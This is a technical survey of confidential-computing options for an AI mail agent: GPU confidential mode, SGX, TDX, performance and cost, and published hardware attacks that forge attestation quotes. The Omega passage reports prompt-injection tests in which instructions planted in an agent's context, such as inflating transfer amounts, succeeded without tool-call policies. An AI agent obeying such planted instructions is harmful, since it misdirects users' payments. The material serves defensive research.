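NVIDIA's release notes explicitly mention memory encryption for only one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. Its memory chips are outside the processor package, where an attacker can reach the wires more easily. For the Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises one protected domain across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. It lists GPU memory as protected but doesn't specify whether by encryption or by a firewall.

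| GPU | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Not encrypted | Behind a firewall, not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted, up to eight GPUs | Behind a firewall; encryption unclear |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | One GPU per virtual machine | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Protected across 72 GPUs | Protected; method not specified |

Developers who need several GPUs therefore have a good reason to choose Blackwell over Hopper. Developers who worry about physical attacks on GPU memory should first ask NVIDIA for a written answer about them.

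### Direct access without a bounce buffer

Copying everything through a bounce buffer takes time because the driver has to encrypt and decrypt it in software. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one CPU core at a time does this work for each GPU, which limits transfers to roughly 10 GB a second. In a white paper on confidential AI, Intel calls bounce buffers a "stepping stone" to TDX Connect, which lets a device read and write a TDX virtual machine's private memory directly. AMD's equivalent is SEV-TIO.

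With TDX Connect, the GPU first proves its identity and which firmware it runs to Intel's TDX module, which passes the evidence to the virtual machine. If the virtual machine accepts it, the processor lets that GPU access private memory directly, and hardware at both ends encrypts the traffic between them. The driver no longer has to encrypt anything or decide which data need it, so it cannot leave a header unprotected by mistake. But the virtual machine has to trust the GPU more, because a faulty GPU with direct access may reach more than the data it receives and returns, which is all it could damage through a bounce buffer.

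The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support direct access. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as a future option for Blackwell but not for Hopper. Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used bounce buffers on both generations, and that Linux gained the first parts of the necessary support in February 2026. Direct access was still missing from the system with B200 GPUs and TDX that Asad and Grunseid tested in mid-2026.

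### Why an SGX enclave needs a virtual machine in between

According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur specify Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) gives the same requirement for the H100. None of these sources lists SGX as an alternative. Intel's white paper recommends both SGX and TDX for models that run on the processor, but only TDX Connect for models that need an accelerator.

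SGX does not fit with a GPU's confidential mode because the GPU's driver runs in the operating system's kernel, outside any enclave. In this mode, the driver holds the keys for the encrypted session. On an SGX server, the GPU could still send a valid report, but the operator would have those keys and could read every prompt.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to include an accelerator, such as a GPU, in a protected system. In one, called native support, the accelerator itself decrypts the data and proves what it is running. In the simpler version of native support, only the accelerator has the key, and the CPU just forwards encrypted data. This would suit SGX, because an enclave could encrypt a prompt for the GPU and let an untrusted driver carry it. But the H100 uses the other version of native support, in which the GPU shares keys with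 a protected environment on the CPU, and NVIDIA supports only virtual machines in that role.

The other way is bridging, in which the CPU's protected environment takes sole control of an ordinary accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", because data travel to the accelerator unencrypted. SGX cannot reserve a device for one enclave, so bridging would require new hardware. Gu and colleagues mention HIX, a 2019 research design that changed the connection between the processor and its devices but did not protect against physical attacks on that connection or on GPU memory.

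An enclave can still use a protected GPU indirectly. For the mail agent, the connection would work like this:

1. The virtual machine starts, sets up its session with the GPU and checks the GPU's report.
2. The enclave checks the virtual machine by remote attestation. The virtual machine sends the GPU's report along with its own TDX quote, and the enclave checks both.
3. The virtual machine checks the enclave's SGX quote in the same way.
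4. The two open an encrypted channel between them, and the virtual machine passes prompts to the GPU and replies back to the enclave.

The enclave has to check the virtual machine as well as the GPU, because it relies on the virtual machine's measured code to use that GPU and keep the prompt private. A GPU report proves only that a GPU is genuine. The check assumes that nobody can forge the GPU's report or the virtual machine's. The enclave and the virtual machine can run on the same server if it supports both SGX and TDX, or on separate servers.

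This arrangement does little to protect prompts. The virtual machine decrypts them before sending them to the GPU, so its guest kernel and firmware, some three million lines of code, become part of the TCB for the user's mail even if an enclave handles the prompt first. The developer could instead put the prompt-handling code in the virtual machine and avoid a second protected environment.

The payment broker benefits more. The access token never has to enter the virtual machine, so a flaw in the agent's attachment reader cannot expose it. The broker can also refuse any request that does not come over the attested channel, which prevents the operator from altering payment requests or sending their own. An SGX broker could not prevent this while the agent ran in ordinary memory. The broker still needs its spending policy, because a fake invoice could mislead the agent.

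### Why the measured slowdowns differ

Published measurements of confidential mode range from almost no slowdown to a loss of more than a third. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on a rented Azure H100 with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) sent requests at a fixed rate to an H100 on Google Cloud. The other results in the table are for Blackwell GPUs.

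| Source | GPU and model | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, Llama 2 7B | 4.4% to 7.5% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Mistral 7B | About 21% more latency, 15% less throughput |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27% to 30% more latency, 17% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200, Qwen3-8B | 34% to 39% less throughput |
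| Asad and Grunseid, patched software | B200, Qwen2.5-72B | Usually about 1% less throughput or better, 6.5% at worst |
| NVIDIA | B300, Qwen3.5-397B | 1% to 7.5% less throughput |

Wang and colleagues report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided the difference by the lower throughput in confidential mode. The losses are 15.0% and 17.5% of normal throughput, which is the measure the other sources use.

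The latency figures describe an overloaded server. Judging by the figures, each reply was about 1,000 tokens long, so the 1,459 tokens a second that the server produced in normal mode with Mistral 7B were enough for about one and a half replies a second. The test sent ten requests a second. The average request waited 280 seconds for its first token and finished 35 seconds later. In such a queue, 15% lower throughput makes waits about 18% longer. Once a reply had started, confidential mode made it take about 15% longer with either model. In a second test, which kept the number of open requests constant, replies took 12% to 16% longer with Mistral 7B and about 9% longer with Qwen at most load levels. These figures are a better guide for an agent whose server is not overloaded.

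They are still higher than what Chrapek and colleagues found on the same type of GPU. Wang and colleagues did not record where the time went, so they could not identify the cause. Asad and Grunseid recorded this for the B200, and their results suggest that the serving software can account for differences of this size.

To produce a token, the CPU sends the GPU a series of small jobs. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per job submitted in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, because each command passes through an encrypted channel in confidential mode. With vLLM and a 9-billion-parameter model, one step took about 185 submissions. Confidential mode therefore added 2.28 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step, and throughput fell by a third. The added time does not grow when the server handles more requests together, which would explain why Chrapek and colleagues saw smaller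 losses with larger batches. A program can record the whole series and submit it as a single job. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

The loss of up to 39% had a different cause. After each step, SGLang, another serving program, copies the new token back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode SGLang had to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid removed almost all of the loss by moving the copy to a separate thread and making a few other changes. They work at Confidential.ai, which, like NVIDIA, has a commercial interest in low figures. But they also published the high figures, and a developer who installs standard software may well get those.

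Encrypting NVLink traffic reduces throughput, and software cannot remove this overhead. With a large model on eight B200s, throughput fell by about 3% when each reply had 2,048 tokens, and by 14% when it had 256. In another test, on four GPUs with 256-token replies, throughput fell by 9% for prompts of 4,000 tokens and by 14.5% for prompts of 32,000. Agents often read a long prompt and then write a short tool call, so their slowdown may be closer to the higher figures. A model that fits on one GPU avoids this overhead.

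Loading a model is much slower in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 GB a second in different tests, compared with about 52 GB a second in normal mode. At those speeds, a 7B model's 14 GB of weights would take 1.4 to 4 seconds to load instead of 0.3. Mishra gives overheads of 45% to 70% for work that involves a lot of loading, and at most 7% for steady use of a large model. The mail agent should therefore keep its model on the GPU between requests. Its prompts are too small for transfer speed to matter, since even 10,000 tokens take only tens of kilobytes.

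The added 2.28 milliseconds per token makes a 100-token reply take about a quarter of a second longer, which a single user would hardly notice. By comparison, SpliTEE, which masks data for an untrusted GPU, took 8.4 times as long as the GPU alone. The figures further weaken premise 4, because a developer who leaves SGX for a protected GPU still faces delays when crossing a protected boundary. Sending a job to a protected GPU adds about 12 microseconds, nearly four times the 3.3 assumed for an SGX transition, and the GPU needs many such jobs per token.

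### When a processor is cheaper than a GPU

A protected GPU is much faster than a CPU, but it costs more per hour. Chrapek and colleagues compared the cost of a million tokens from Llama 2 7B on a protected H100 and in TDX virtual machines, at Google Cloud's prices for spare capacity. With 128 tokens in and 128 out, the GPU cost up to twice as much when it handled one request at a time, because most of its capacity went unused. The gap shrank as the batch grew, and the costs were about equal at a batch size of 128.

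Longer inputs make the GPU more cost-effective relative to the processor, even at small batch sizes. With four requests at a time, doubling the input length took the GPU from 86% more expensive than the processor to 10% cheaper. The mail agent's prompts can run to 10,000 tokens, which could make the GPU cheaper per token even though the agent serves only one user. But the comparison assumes that the machine is always busy, and an agent that handles a few dozen emails a day leaves its server idle most of the time. The hourly price then matters more than the cost per token, so a processor may be cheaper despite the long prompts. A company that runs the same agent for thousands of users can fill large batches and would do better with GPUs.

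Chrapek and colleagues did not calculate these costs for SGX. Its overhead on one socket was slightly lower than TDX's, so the result should carry over to an SGX server with the same processor and price. Azure's SGX machines use 3rd-generation Xeons, which lack the matrix-multiplication circuits of the newer Xeons in the study. Those circuits improved performance by only 1% to 4% at the smallest batch sizes, but the gain reached hundreds of percent with large batches. Reading a long prompt also involves a lot of matrix multiplication, so a 10,000-token prompt could keep the user waiting for some time on the older machines.

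## Running the whole agent in a confidential virtual machine

A protected GPU requires a confidential virtual machine to run its driver, and a developer can install the whole mail agent there too, with its tools, credentials and stored notes, without dividing it into sensitive and harmless parts. The agent runs on ordinary Linux, so it can start other programs, control a browser and confine generated code, all of which are difficult or impossible under Gramine in SGX. However, the user has to trust a guest kernel and firmware totaling about three million lines of code.

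### What the virtual machine covers

The plumber's invoice arrives over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. The agent builds the prompt in protected memory and encrypts it before sending it to the GPU. It then turns the reply into a tool call, attaches the payment token and encrypts the request before sending it. The operator therefore can't read the mail, copy the token or change the account number.

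The protection ends where data leave the virtual machine. Forough and colleagues place the model, the agent's working memory, its credentials and the checks on its tool calls inside the protected boundary. Disks, searchable databases and external services are outside it or only partly covered. Asad and colleagues explain that the hardware does not protect data on a disk, so the guest has to encrypt them in software. The disk key can't be in the image from which the virtual machine starts, because the operator can read that image. Instead, the user or a key server has to send the key after checking the quote. Disk encryption also does not stop the operator from restoring an older copy of the disk, which would reset a spending limit stored there.

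Outside services can read whatever the agent sends them. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes a service that runs AI features on encrypted messages in confidential virtual machines. If a user's question needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it out of the virtual machine as plain text to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. Meta does not attach the user's identity, limits each query to 100 characters and allows at most five queries per prompt.

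In its list of threats, Meta writes that prompt injection exposes nothing to outsiders because these features share no data with anyone else. Web search is an exception, and Meta gives the risk of injection as one reason for limiting it to five queries. Five queries could still include a name, an account number and the amount of a bill.

The operator can also learn something from traffic it cannot decrypt. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes a system for private use of language models, lists both traffic analysis and memory reading by the host as risks. NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed Meta's system, concluded that any practical design has some unavoidable risk of this kind. The mail agent's operator can see that a message arrived, that the GPU became busy, and that the machine contacted a payment service a few seconds later. From this, the operator can easily guess that the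 user paid a bill.

Meta sends its users' requests through a relay run by another company, which hides their network addresses, so Meta can't tell whose request a machine is handling. This works because many people share the same machines. It wouldn't work for a mail agent on a server rented in its user's name, because that server handles only one person's requests.

### What the host can still feed in

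A virtual machine takes many kinds of input from its host while it starts, and the measurement may not cover all of them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security firm's audit of Meta's service before launch found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity.

In one case, the virtual machine read settings from a file after the measurement, so a dishonest employee could have added a setting that made Linux load an extra library into a program, and that library could have copied every message. In another, the virtual machine accepted unmeasured tables in which the host describes the hardware, so a hostile hypervisor could have listed a fake device and used it to access protected memory. The quote would have looked correct in both cases. Meta's quotes also contained no random number from the client, so an attacker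 who once stole a machine's keys could have replayed its old quote and impersonated the machine indefinitely.

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits regards the problems as implementation mistakes that other teams are likely to repeat, not as flaws in the idea of a TEE. The mail agent's developer would have to look for the same mistakes. An enclave that only holds a payment token is easier to check because it reads no hardware tables and needs few or no settings from the host.

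### Omega: many agents in one machine

A company that runs agents for thousands of users may have trouble giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine. Bodea and colleagues measured a start-up time of about 18 seconds per machine, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 on a server. Their system, Omega, puts many agents into a single SEV-SNP virtual machine with an H100 GPU. It separates them with AMD's privilege levels, which let the processor restrict the memory each part of the virtual machine can access.

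| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (most trusted) | A small monitor | Sets the other levels' memory permissions and records measurements during start-up |
| 1 | A platform built on Linux, and an orchestrator | Controls the GPU, storage and network, starts agents and checks their tool calls |
| 2 (least trusted) | The agents and the program that runs the model | Must ask level 1 for anything outside its own memory |

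An ordinary quote from a confidential virtual machine covers only what was loaded at the start. A user of Omega can also find out which model and which agent produced an answer:

1. The processor measures the monitor and includes the result in its signed report.
2. The monitor measures the firmware and the platform as they load, and stops the start-up if either differs from the expected value.
3. The platform checks the GPU. The user receives the evidence for all of this, tied to a random number the user supplied and to the key for an encrypted connection.
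4. The first time someone uses an agent, Omega measures its code, its policy, the model and any LoRA adapter added to it.
5. After each task, Omega measures the user's input, the user's policy and the result. It combines them with the stored measurements in a new report.

Checking the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Omega can reuse most of this work, so each later task needs about 0.2 seconds. Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that if a user accepts the final report, the result came from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the hardware's own reports.

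Agents have no direct network access, so every tool call passes through the orchestrator, which checks it against a policy that the agent can't read or change. A policy can restrict which services the agent contacts, which functions it calls, what values it passes and how often it calls them, or it can require the user's approval. The mail agent's policy could limit payments to €200 and restrict which addresses the agent may send mail to. An SGX credential broker can't enforce the address restriction unless it also holds the token for the mail account.

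To test the policies, Bodea and colleagues put malicious instructions into an agent's context. The five kinds of attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without a policy and in none with one. But the team wrote each policy for the attack it had to stop. In one attack, the malicious instruction was to add 1,000 to the amount of any money transfer. The policy for that attack was to ask the user, so the 0% success rate depends on the user noticing the wrong amount.

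The policies also did not restore normal tool-call accuracy when malicious instructions were present. The best of three models made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use, 71.2% with malicious instructions, and 81% with both the malicious instructions and the policy.

The team compared Omega's speed with that of three other ways to run the same agents on simulated websites, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

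| Omega compared with | Starting an agent | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|
| One confidential virtual machine per agent | 181 times as fast | 5% to 20% shorter |
| One ordinary virtual machine per agent | 65 times as fast | 7% longer on average |
| One container per agent | 3.3 times as slow | 36% longer on average |

The ordinary virtual machines and the containers used the GPU without its confidential mode, which explains part of their lead. According to the paper's introduction, Omega matches the performance of unprotected systems, but this somewhat overstates its performance, given the 36% figure. The turn times also exclude the time spent measuring code for attestation. Omega's quick start matters to a provider that launches agents on demand, but the mail agent runs for months, so its user would hardly care about 18 seconds at startup.

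The prototype in these tests ran without the privilege-level isolation or the trusted start-up, and only Linux separated the agents from the orchestrator. Nobody has yet measured the complete design.

Much of Omega's design recreates small trusted parts inside a large protected machine. SGX provides such a part from the start, and Omega's version is less complete because its policy checks run at level 1, on top of Linux and a Python orchestrator. Only the monitor is comparable to a small enclave. An attacker who broke into level 1 would expose every user's agent in that machine, whereas separate virtual machines would limit the damage to one agent.

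### EnclaveX: attesting one program inside the machine

The people who manage a virtual machine can be a danger too. Companies often run programs on many servers with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine and act there with full rights. The machine's quote does not change when they do. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, address this by giving secrets to one approved program instead of to the whole machine. Their system combines SCONE with a TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA H200:

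1. The user attests a key service, which runs in its own TEE, and gives it a policy that names the permitted machine and program.
2. The virtual machine starts and sends the key service its own quote and the GPU's report. If both are acceptable, the service gives a signing key to a module in the guest's kernel.
3. The module measures the program and signs the result.
4. The key service compares the measurement with the policy and sends the program its secrets.

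If an administrator starts a different program in the virtual machine, its measurement does not match the approved program's, so it receives no secrets. SGX was designed to attest individual programs in this way. However, EnclaveX runs SCONE in a simulation mode that relies on the virtual machine's memory protection, so within the machine only the guest kernel stops the administrator from accessing the approved program's memory. Schambach and colleagues disabled the kernel's memory-dumping functions, but a flaw in the kernel could still expose the secrets. EnclaveX therefore reproduces SGX's attestation of a program but not its isolation from the operating system.

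Attesting the program added only 15 milliseconds to the 1.16 seconds needed to attest the machine and GPU, and the model ran as fast as in a plain TDX virtual machine with the same protected GPU. But the team used a pre-production server whose quotes Intel's software could not verify, so they skipped that check. They also installed the signing key by hand. The tests therefore measured how long the steps take but did not establish that the whole chain works on a production server.

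### What large private-AI services run on

Several companies now offer AI services designed so that even their own staff can't read users' data. Meta, Google and Apple describe the hardware, Google in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) and Apple in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

| Service | Protection on the processor | Hardware for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Private Processing | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode |
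| Google, Private AI Compute | AMD SEV-SNP | Google's own TPU chips on a specially hardened platform |
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Intel TDX | NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode |
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute in Apple's data centres | Apple's own chips | Apple's own chips |

Apple announced its expansion to Google Cloud in June 2026, for tasks including complex reasoning and agents' tool use. Google's account of the project, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), gives the GPU generation. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents similar work as research. All of these designs except Apple's own chips and Google's TPU platform protect user data in confidential virtual machines, and none uses SGX enclaves to protect it.

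Apple adds safeguards beyond the virtual machine's own protection. It counts the host's software as part of the trusted computing base (TCB) and promises to publish all the service's binaries for inspection. It also keeps a ledger of approved hardware that nobody can alter unnoticed. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, it requires evidence from at least two independent vendors. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview in summer 2026.

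These services are better evidence that a model can run privately than that a whole agent can. All three companies discard a user's data after the request or session. Meta's virtual machines, for example, store no conversations, so the user's phone sends the history again with every request. The mail agent has to work while the phone is off, so it must store access tokens and a record of its payments. Where it keeps its secrets therefore matters more than it does for a service that retains no data.

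### Three layouts for the mail agent

The developer can put only the credentials in an SGX enclave, put everything in one confidential virtual machine, or combine that machine with a separate SGX enclave for keys. The table assumes that the hardware works as specified and that the key enclave never gives out the payment token.

| Danger | SGX for credentials only | One confidential machine | Key enclave and confidential machine |
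|---|---|---|---|
| The operator copies the payment token | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| The operator reads mail and prompts | Possible | Prevented | Prevented |
| The operator changes a payment request | Possible within the spending policy | Prevented | Prevented |
| A flaw in the attachment reader exposes the payment token | Prevented | Possible | Prevented |
| A fake invoice misleads the agent | Spending policy limits the loss | Same, if the developer adds a policy | Spending policy limits the loss |

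Using SGX only for credentials works best for an agent whose access rights are valuable but whose data are not secret. For example, if an agent orders office supplies, an operator who reads its orders learns little, but one who copies its payment token can steal money. The developer only has to write and check a small enclave, and the rest of the agent can run anywhere. This is the weakest choice for the mail agent, because the mail itself is most of what the user wants to protect.

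A single confidential virtual machine suits the mail agent much better, especially if a small team builds it or it needs a browser. The developer does not have to split the program, and the user's device checks one virtual machine and its GPU. The remaining weakness is that the payment token shares a machine with code that opens strangers' attachments. The developer can reduce this risk by confining the attachment reader and setting a low spending limit on the token.

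In the combined layout, the enclave checks the virtual machine's quote and the GPU's report before it gives out any secret. TDX already uses an enclave in a similar way. According to Schambach and colleagues, a quoting enclave outside the virtual machine holds the key that signs the machine's quotes.

The key enclave has to give the virtual machine some secrets, such as the key to its disk. It also releases the mailbox token, because the virtual machine needs the contents of the inbox and withholding the token would protect little. Once the virtual machine has these secrets, they are as exposed to its flaws as they would be without the enclave. The enclave still controls which machines receive them, and it can refuse a build found to have a security hole. The payment token stays in the enclave, which makes the payments.

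This control requires an up-to-date list of approved builds. Meta releases a new base image every week. If the mail agent's developer did the same and wrote the list into the enclave's code, MRENCLAVE would change every week too. The enclave could accept a signed list instead, but then anyone with the signing key could approve a virtual machine that leaks the mail. Meta deals with a similar problem by recording each approved build in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare, so that outsiders can discover a secret approval.

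The operator might also give the enclave an old list that still includes a flawed build. SGX servers have no built-in counter to detect this, so the list needs an expiry date and the enclave needs a trustworthy clock. The signature on Meta's list of withdrawn builds, for example, expires after 24 hours.

The key enclave does not have to use SGX. Apple keeps its service's attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input. An SGX enclave can do the same job with far less code, although a virtual machine with a minimal kernel such as Gramine-TDX would reduce the difference. Using SGX can also require renting a second machine, because Azure offers SGX and TDX on different machine types and AMD's processors do not have SGX.

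The combined layout is worth this effort for a company that runs agents for many customers and constantly starts and stops virtual machines. One well-checked enclave can serve all of those machines, and a flaw in one agent's tools does not let an attacker steal a payment token. A single user with a €500 weekly limit has less to lose and would probably do better with one confidential virtual machine.

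## When the hardware's own secrets leak

The comparison of layouts for the mail agent assumed that the hardware works as specified and keeps its attestation keys secret. An attestation key signs the quotes that a remote user checks to confirm that an enclave or confidential virtual machine is genuine. Researchers first extracted such keys from SGX in 2018, and since 2025 they have done so on fully updated servers using less than $1,000 of equipment.

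### What a stolen key allows

On an Intel server, a second Intel enclave, the provisioning certification enclave, signs the quoting enclave's key with a key that is unique to the processor and certified by Intel. The user's device verifies this chain of signatures back to Intel.

Someone who extracts the certified key can sign a quote for any measurement without using an enclave. Suppose the mail user's device asks the payment broker for a quote, and an attacker's ordinary program answers instead. The program returns a forged quote containing the published MRENCLAVE, the device's random number and the program's own public key. The quote passes all the device's checks, so the device encrypts the payment token with that public key, and the attacker decrypts it.

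The stolen key can come from a server other than the one the user rents. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker with one machine's key can sign forged quotes on any processor. An operator who controls only the software on the user's server could therefore buy another SGX server, extract its key at home and use it to deceive the device. If the device accepts every genuine Intel processor, its security depends on the physical security of all of them, including those that attackers own.

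An attacker may be able to steal the token without forging a quote. They can run the real broker on their own server, divert the user's connection to it, and read the token from memory with a physical attack. The quote is genuine, but it shows which code is running, not where. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on such diversions led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a quote to an encrypted connection, and none prevented relay attacks. Meta's Private Processing is among the affected systems. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that the stronger methods, which tie the quote to the server's certificate, fail only if a private key leaks from the protected environment.

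### Foreshadow and Intel's recovery procedure

Two research teams independently discovered the Foreshadow attack and disclosed it in August 2018. Processors save time by working ahead, sometimes using data before checking whether the program is allowed to read it. Foreshadow exploited this to read enclave data from the processor's fastest cache. It needed only software running on the same machine, and the researchers used it to obtain SGX attestation keys.

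Intel could repair this flaw with new microcode, but it also had to make verifiers stop trusting unrepaired machines, which it does through a procedure called TCB recovery. An update raises the security version in the machine's quotes and changes the processor's attestation keys. Intel also issues new certificates and reference data, which verifiers can use to recognise outdated machines. On current SGX servers, the operator can often install the microcode without a restart, but has to close all enclaves before the new version can appear in quotes.

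Recovery can be slow. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable SGX machines still counted as trusted months after disclosures in 2022. The twelve-month delay in Intel's standard reference data can have the same effect. Intel disclosed its latest fixes, which apply only to TDX, on 10 February 2026, but verifiers on the standard setting will not get the matching data until 10 February 2027.

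The procedure also needs a repaired version to move to. For the physical attacks that researchers published in autumn 2025, there isn't one.

### Reading the memory bus

All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. They exploit the weaker memory protection that Intel accepted in exchange for larger enclaves. The equipment figures below come from SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, a statement by KU Leuven, and Chuang and colleagues.

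| Attack | Equipment | Machines | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000, second-hand | 3rd-generation Xeons with DDR4 memory | An SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Read and write access to SGX memory, and a break of AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Newer Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Keys that can forge SGX and TDX quotes, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

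WireTap is a passive attack. Encrypted values repeat in these servers' memory, so the researchers could match them to known values and work out the key. They told The Hacker News (2025) that this lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

Battering RAM uses an interposer to interfere with memory. The interposer behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the checks Intel and AMD added after an earlier attack. It later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven's researchers say the attack leaves no trace, and that attackers could reach a server through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance.

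In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Lee, Jung and colleagues had already shown in 2020, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, that an observer could follow an enclave's memory accesses. Chuang and colleagues put the cost of that kind of set-up at about $170,000, whereas theirs needs only second-hand parts and simple soldering.

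Researchers extracted an Intel key from a machine that Intel's attestation rated as fully up to date, by watching it sign a single quote. SGX and TDX both depend on the provisioning certification enclave, so an attacker with one stolen key can forge quotes for either.

The forged TDX quotes also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from a GPU in another computer as their own, then ran programs without protection, including one that gives users access to a language model. This worked without breaking the GPU because only the virtual machine's quote ties a GPU to that virtual machine. If the mail agent ran on such a system, the user's device would receive valid evidence for both the processor and the GPU while the operator read the mail.

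An attacker can also steal an application's secrets without taking the attestation key. Chuang and colleagues did this to Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions confidential. They extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain a master key that all the machines shared, which exposed the whole network. A credential service that kept one master key for all its customers would have the same weakness.

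### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat models

Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption is not meant to prevent such attacks. It did not plan to assign them a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the DDR5 attack. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, AMD likewise says that it plans no mitigation, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

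Neither company changed its threat model in response. Intel had described these limits in 2021, and Google's security review of TDX describes its main purpose as protection against a hostile host, including the hypervisor, operating system and start-up firmware. But many customers want more protection than that. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. If physical attacks are out of scope, the company that runs the chip is still responsible for part of its security. The mail user still has to trust the security of the cloud company's buildings and the people who work in them, though no longer its software.

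Intel suggests its optional integrity mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and says the mode is available on 5th-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Azure's SGX machines use 3rd-generation Xeons, which Intel does not list. The mode would not stop an attacker who only observes the bus. Intel has also said that microcode cannot change how the encryption engine works.

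A better engine would require new processors, and Intel may drop SGX before it builds one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel announced in October 2026 that Diamond Rapids will be its last processor line with SGX. Intel had previously said it had no plans to deprecate SGX on servers. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and concentrate on TDX.

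### New attacks in 2026

DDRop, an attack disclosed in September 2026, makes a server's memory ignore selected writes, so that the processor later reads old data as if it were current. The attacker needs one brief visit to install a device built from $159 of parts, and controls the rest of the attack through software. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers as affected, but its most serious results concern TDX.

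In one test, researchers replaced the recorded measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a legitimate one. TDX then issued a valid report for the false measurement, so they did not need to steal a key. In another test, they switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory unencrypted. TDX's stronger integrity mode prevents the second attack but not the first.

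Two other attacks use software alone, with no physical access to the machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026), also from September, describes an attack on AMD SEV-SNP that lets a malicious hypervisor read and change a virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An update can change the keys derived from the seed but not the seed itself, so an attacker who has the seed can forge a report that shows a machine as fully updated.

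Both of these attacks come from a hostile hypervisor, which SEV-SNP is supposed to stop, so AMD cannot dismiss them as physical attacks. They also matter to Meta and Google, whose private AI services use SEV-SNP, because physical security at a data centre does not stop software attacks.

### Whether a small enclave loses less

A small enclave has an advantage over a virtual machine when the problem is a flaw in code. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists 24 groups of vulnerabilities from five recovery rounds between February 2024 and February 2026. Eleven of them needed a fix on 5th-generation Xeons. Seven were fixed by a new version of the TDX module, which SGX enclaves do not use, and the other four by changes to microcode or start-up firmware, which enclaves also depend on. Intel (2026) rated the TDX module's February flaws as high severity and has since disclosed another with the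 same rating. A virtual machine's own kernel and settings can add more flaws, like those Trail of Bits found in Meta's service.

Reducing the amount of code in an enclave or virtual machine does not protect against the extraction of an Intel attestation key, because the key is stored elsewhere. Forging a quote for a 3,000-line signing routine is as easy as forging one for a virtual machine with three million lines of code, and the same key can sign both. Premise 1, that a small TCB is safer, therefore does not apply to this danger.

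The loss depends on which secrets the user would send to the forged environment. The table shows this for the mail agent, assuming the attacker can also divert the connection.

| What the attacker imitates | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| An SGX enclave for credentials only | The payment token |
| One confidential virtual machine | Payment and mailbox tokens, and the disk key |
| The virtual machine in the combined layout | The mailbox token and the disk key |
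| The key enclave in the combined layout | Everything the device sends to the key enclave |

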